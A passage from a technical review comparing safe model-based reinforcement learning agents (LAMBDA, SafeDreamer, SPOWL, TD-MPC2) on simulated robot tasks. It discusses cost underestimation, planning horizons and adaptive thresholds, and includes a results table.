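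SafeDreamer's planner simulates about 11 million steps over an episode of 250 decisions, close to LAMBDA's 12 million. But LAMBDA receives no new real data until the next episode, so its policy can drift towards a hazard missing from its data for 100 updates before data from a real violation can correct it.

LAMBDA nevertheless finished within the standard budget, so this much training in imagination doesn't necessarily cause a harmful gap, although LAMBDA's pessimism may have offset one. The natural test would be to run it with 10 or 1,000 updates per episode, but As and colleagues don't report doing so.

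As et al. replaced LAMBDA's policy with a cross-entropy planner that used the same world model and rejected plans it predicted to be unsafe. LAMBDA performed considerably better than this planner. The researchers attribute the gap to the planner's lack of critics, which made it short-sighted. They believe the planner failed to find the goal when it was out of view, whereas LAMBDA usually turned on the spot until the goal appeared.

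That explanation is about reward, and As and colleagues don't discuss the planner's cost separately or compare either agent's predicted cost with its measured cost. The swap also removed the critics and LAMBDA's way of handling the constraint, so it changed much more than the strength of the optimisation. The result shows that a good world model isn't enough for a planner with a short horizon, but it gives little evidence about cost underestimation.

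SafeDreamer's variants allow a comparison by task, though again mostly of reward:

- On PointButton1, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, the variant that trains a policy in imagination. Huang and colleagues suggest that planning before each action helps the robot respond to moving obstacles.
- On PointPush1, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly. Both online variants had difficulty finding this trick, perhaps because their plans were too short and too few.
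- On PointGoal2, adding a cost critic and a multiplier to the online planner made it more cautious than OSRP.

If online search had badly exploited the cost model, OSRP's measured cost should have been high, because OSRP has no multiplier to compensate. Its nearly zero cost is evidence against severe exploitation at this level of search. The strict budget may still have kept the measured cost low despite a moderate error, and nobody can tell how large the error was without the predicted costs.

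*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot-arm policies with a learned world model. It reports a mean predicted cost of 0.101 against a limit of 0.2, but notes that this does not establish that the robot satisfies the original constraint in deployment. A policy trained to keep predicted cost low should produce a similar figure even if the predictions are wrong.

### Switching between a policy and a planner

SPOWL, the agent that *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* introduced, limits its dependence on planning. It trains a cautious policy and also searches for plans, but looks only three steps ahead and relies on critics for everything later. The planner prefers plans that meet two conditions:

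$$J^M\ge d^R,\qquad J_c^M\le d^c$$

Here $J^M$ and $J_c^M$ are a plan's predicted return and cost, and $d^R$ and $d^c$ are the average predictions for plans that the policy generates from the same state. If no plan qualifies, the search uses the policy's plans instead. SPOWL then takes the planned action only if the critics predict no less return and no more cost than for the policy's action.

Because the cost threshold is relative, a uniform error in scale cancels out, but the threshold doesn't protect against errors that favour particular plans. The planner searches many candidates and can pick one with an unusually low cost estimate, and the second check uses the same cost critics that helped score the plan.

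The designers tested fixed thresholds from 1 to 25 on a cost estimate that included the critic, and the results show why they wanted an adaptive threshold. Low thresholds stopped the agent from exploring, and higher ones sharply increased violations. Early in training, the critic's estimates were high because the policy really was unsafe, and reward improved only after those estimates fell below the threshold.

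Leaving out the critic produced the opposite problem. The agent learned to collect reward faster, and the designers attribute this partly to early cost predictions that were too low because unsafe examples were scarce. A threshold of 1 over three steps would also permit about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. Much smaller thresholds kept the agent safe but greatly reduced its reward.

The SPOWL paper also tested the effect of changing the cost estimate directly. It trained several cost critics and used their lowest, average or highest prediction as the training target. Using the lowest, which the paper describes as underestimation, led to dangerous violations, while using the highest degraded the agent's performance. The average worked best. This supports the claim that low cost estimates cause real violations, although the experiment varied the critics' estimates rather than the amount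 of planning.

On PointGoal1, planning alone earned more reward than the policy alone but led to more violations during training, which the designers attributed to the cost model learning slowly. On PointPush1, planning reduced violations, perhaps because it helped the robot avoid leaving the box in an awkward place. On DoggoGoal1, the policy learned faster, and planning caught up only near the end. Planning therefore doesn't have a consistent effect on safety, even within one agent design.

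The planner chose more than 60% of the full SPOWL agent's actions. The table compares this agent with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, the planning agent that SPOWL builds on. TD-MPC2 ignores cost. All three agents received sensor readings and trained for five million steps.

| Task | SPOWL: return | SPOWL: cost | SafeDreamer: return | SafeDreamer: cost | TD-MPC2: return | TD-MPC2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
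| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 20.8 | 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 34.8 | 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 27.9 | 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 61.0 | 70.9 |

SPOWL kept its cost at 5.4 or below on every task while earning much more reward than SafeDreamer. A three-step search can therefore be enough when a usable cost critic covers the rest of the episode, which fits Huang and colleagues' explanation of why the simulator planner did poorly. SPOWL's cost was highest on PointButton1, where planning with perfect predictions had also done poorly.
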